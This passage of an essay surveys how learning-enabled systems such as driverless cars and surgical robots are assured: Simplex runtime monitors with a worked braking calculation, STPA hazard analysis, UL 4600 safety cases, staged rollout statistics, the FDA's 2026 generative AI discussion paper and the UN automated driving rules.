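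*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the large network unproven and verifying the smaller parts around it. The network would pass on an explicit list of objects and positions, along with how uncertain each one is and the conditions in which it is reliable. Engineers could then prove that the planner behaves safely whenever the list is accurate within the stated limits. This division of work is sensible, but engineers would still have to establish the list's accuracy by testing. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception alone can't remove this uncertainty in an open environment.

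### Monitors with a simpler fallback

If engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can limit when it runs the system. The Simplex design combines a learned controller with a runtime monitor and a simpler, verified controller. The learned controller runs the system by default, and the monitor switches to the simpler one before a safe takeover becomes impossible.

For a car approaching an obstacle, the learned controller may stay in charge while

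*d* > *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*) + *m*

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *τ* the time until the next check, *a* the strongest acceleration the learned controller could command, *b* the fallback's braking and *m* a safety margin. The terms with *a* are there because the learned controller might do the worst possible thing just before the switch.

At 15 metres a second, with checks every 0.2 seconds, *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and a margin of two metres, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at about 29.4 metres. A major strength of the design is that this holds even if the learned controller has a failure mode nobody has imagined. Engineers need to understand only the fallback and the switching rule.

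They also need accurate values for *d* and *b*. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 3 m/s², a car that switches at 29.4 metres could still hit the obstacle at about nine metres a second. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same network will not switch at all. A monitor that uses laser measurements to check for anything solid ahead is more independent, and doesn't have to identify the object as a person.

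A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. Braking to a stop is usually safe on a quiet street, but on a freeway another vehicle may hit the stationary car. Pulling over was meant to be a safe response, but Cruise's taxi did it with a woman underneath.

A surgical robot may have no safe action during part of an operation. Suppose it has cut halfway through an artery when its monitor detects that a clip is slipping. If the robot stops, the patient bleeds. Withdrawing the instrument could tear the vessel further, and finishing the cut means relying on the controller the monitor has just rejected. The remaining fallback is the surgeon, who may need several seconds to understand the problem and take control.

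A pause before each irreversible action would reduce this danger, especially if the robot used the pause to test whether both clips hold. The check would not help if the robot had securely clipped the wrong duct, because every condition would appear satisfied.

### Analysing the whole control structure

A monitor protects against the hazards that engineers have written rules for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for working out what those rules should be. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the machine, including software, remote staff and managers, showing the commands each gives and the information each receives. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe and what could lead a controller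 to give it anyway.

In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways. This table shows how each might apply to a driverless car's command to pull over after a collision.

| Unsafe command | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't pull over when it should | Another vehicle hits it in a live lane |
| The car pulls over when it shouldn't | It drags a person who is underneath |
| It pulls over too early or too late | It moves before anyone has checked around it |
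| It stops too soon or continues too long | It blocks two lanes, or keeps pushing against an obstruction |

The second row raises the question of what the car's software would have to get wrong about a collision for the car to move with a person underneath. It could classify the collision as a minor side impact, as the Cruise taxi's software did. This can happen without any component breaking, so an analysis that considered only broken parts could miss it.

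The method also covers people, so a diagram of Waymo's system would include the remote agents who answer queries from the cars. An analyst who asked what happens when an agent wrongly answers "No" to a query about a school bus would have identified the failure in Austin without examining any code.

These examples benefit from hindsight. A car with ten important commands, four ways for each to be unsafe and 20 driving situations has 800 combinations. A team can review those in a few weeks, but the review will cover a person trapped under the car only if someone has put that situation on the list. STPA helps analysts use their imagination systematically, but the analysis will miss any situation that none of them imagines.

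### Safety cases under UL 4600

A safety case connects a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in Phoenix", to the evidence for it through a series of smaller claims. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should cover. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the maker has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark. Koopman, who criticized Waymo's quick fixes, helped write it.

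The lists let a new team use what other engineers have learned from earlier failures. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that no test has checked. For example, a claim that two sensors rarely fail together may depend on separate tests of each sensor, none of them in heavy rain.

UL 4600 also calls for makers to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release. Suppose a safety case assumed that a car would drive into dangerous flood water no more than once in 100 million miles. A fleet covering two million miles a week would drive about eight million miles in a month. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more such events in that month would be about 0.3 percent. Two Waymo cars entered flood water in April 2026. A company that had made this assumption should have concluded from those two events that the assumption was almost certainly wrong, without waiting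 for anyone to be hurt.

A safety case can be well organised and still be wrong. The people who write it want the product approved, so it is easy for them to collect supporting evidence and stop there. An assessor can challenge a weak argument or point out a listed item that the case omits, but is less likely to notice a hazard that is in neither the case nor the lists.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release exposes a system to real situations that its testers may not have imagined. A maker puts a new version into a few cars or hospitals, watches for problems, and expands the release if it finds none.

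How well a staged rollout works depends on how often the failure occurs. If the first stage has 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, they will cover 70,000 miles in a week. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 miles should appear about seven times. If the maker had updated all 3,000 cars at once, the failure would have appeared about 210 times in the same week. Staging therefore prevents most of the harm from common failures.

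A failure that occurs once in a million miles has only a 7 percent chance of appearing during the first stage. It will probably go unnoticed until the whole fleet has the software, when it should appear about twice a week. With Waymo's school bus problem, too, monitoring detected the first known case only after the new software was in wide use.

This method puts people near the machine at risk. Developers can avoid some of that risk with shadow operation, in which the new software runs on live data but doesn't control the machine, so its mistakes don't endanger anyone. But this is an open-loop test, so it can't show how errors build up once the software is in control.

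### The FDA's question about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a similar exchange in medicine. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, concerns devices whose AI produces open-ended outputs such as text. MedTech Dive reports that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Driverless cars pose the same difficulty.

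The FDA's paper considers a "competency-based" evaluation, which, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two parts. Benchmarks would test the device's knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behaviour, and its ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Clinical confirmation could then range from shadow operation to a full clinical study, depending on the risk. The agency suggests comparing devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice.

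Passing an examination is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a doctor, although neither can be tested on every possible patient. Medical examinations, like driving tests, rely on the examiners' long experience of other people, and nobody has comparable experience of a new model. New doctors also spend years under supervision. A bad doctor harms only their own patients, while a faulty model could make the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

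The agency also asks whether it might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring after release. Suppose it required an injury-free trial of 300 patients instead of 3,000. A device that injures one patient in 100 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing the smaller trial and practically no chance of passing the larger one. If it passed and was then used on another 2,700 patients, it would injure about 27 of them. Monitoring that detected the problem after three injuries would end its use after about 300 patients.

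Shortening trials could be worthwhile if patients gained access to a much better treatment years earlier. But this depends on monitoring that can connect an injury to its cause, which the public reports about the TruDi navigation system did not do. Shortening them before better monitoring is in place would be unwise.

The FDA has not decided anything yet. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's paper poses 26 questions. The agency accepted comments until 19 October. It says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper is about generative AI, so it wouldn't necessarily apply to a surgical robot with a learned motion policy.

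### The UN rules on automated driving

For cars, international rules are closer to taking effect. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible simulators, recorded driving data and continuous monitoring after release. The car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

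The two sets have different legal routes. One is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. On 30 July 2026, the UN notified members that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). It therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month.

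That shorter period fits the other set, the Global Technical Regulation. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, such a regulation usually takes effect about a month after notification, but each country must then write it into its own law before anyone can enforce it. The United States doesn't belong to the 1958 treaty, so this second route is the one that matters for Waymo.

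The rules go well beyond conventional validation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation as requiring virtual, track and road tests, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach makes sense for machines that no fixed list of tests can cover, but it depends heavily on how competent and independent the assessors are. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

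### Is "conventional validation" a straw man?

An engineer at a driverless car company could object that showing conventional validation to be inadequate proves very little if no serious developer relies on it alone. ISO 21448 already requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, UL 4600 requires a safety case, and the UN rules add monitoring in service.

This description is largely right for the leading car developers. Waymo's documented process, for example, goes well beyond a fixed list of scenarios.

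The law does not always require what developers document, however. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The United States does not require federal approval before a new car goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that the car meets federal standards, and states such as California also require permits for driverless operation. A less careful company could therefore do much less than Waymo in some places, and the UN rules will change this only where countries adopt them.

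Surgical robots are regulated more conventionally. Most of the cleared robots that Lee and colleagues examined reached the market because they were similar to an older device, often without clinical test data. This shows that the FDA's usual route was designed for machines whose behaviour changes little from one model to the next. Few of the robots had any reported machine learning, so we can't infer from them how the agency would treat a robot that chooses its own cuts.

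The newer methods are also not yet routine in research. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed proposals for AI agents in four fields, including one that covers autonomous vehicles and robots, and found limited integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring in every field.

Standards committees added safety cases, field monitoring and searches for unknown scenarios because they did not think passing the older tests was enough. Their decision is evidence that conventional validation alone can leave risks undiscovered, though it also makes that argument less original.
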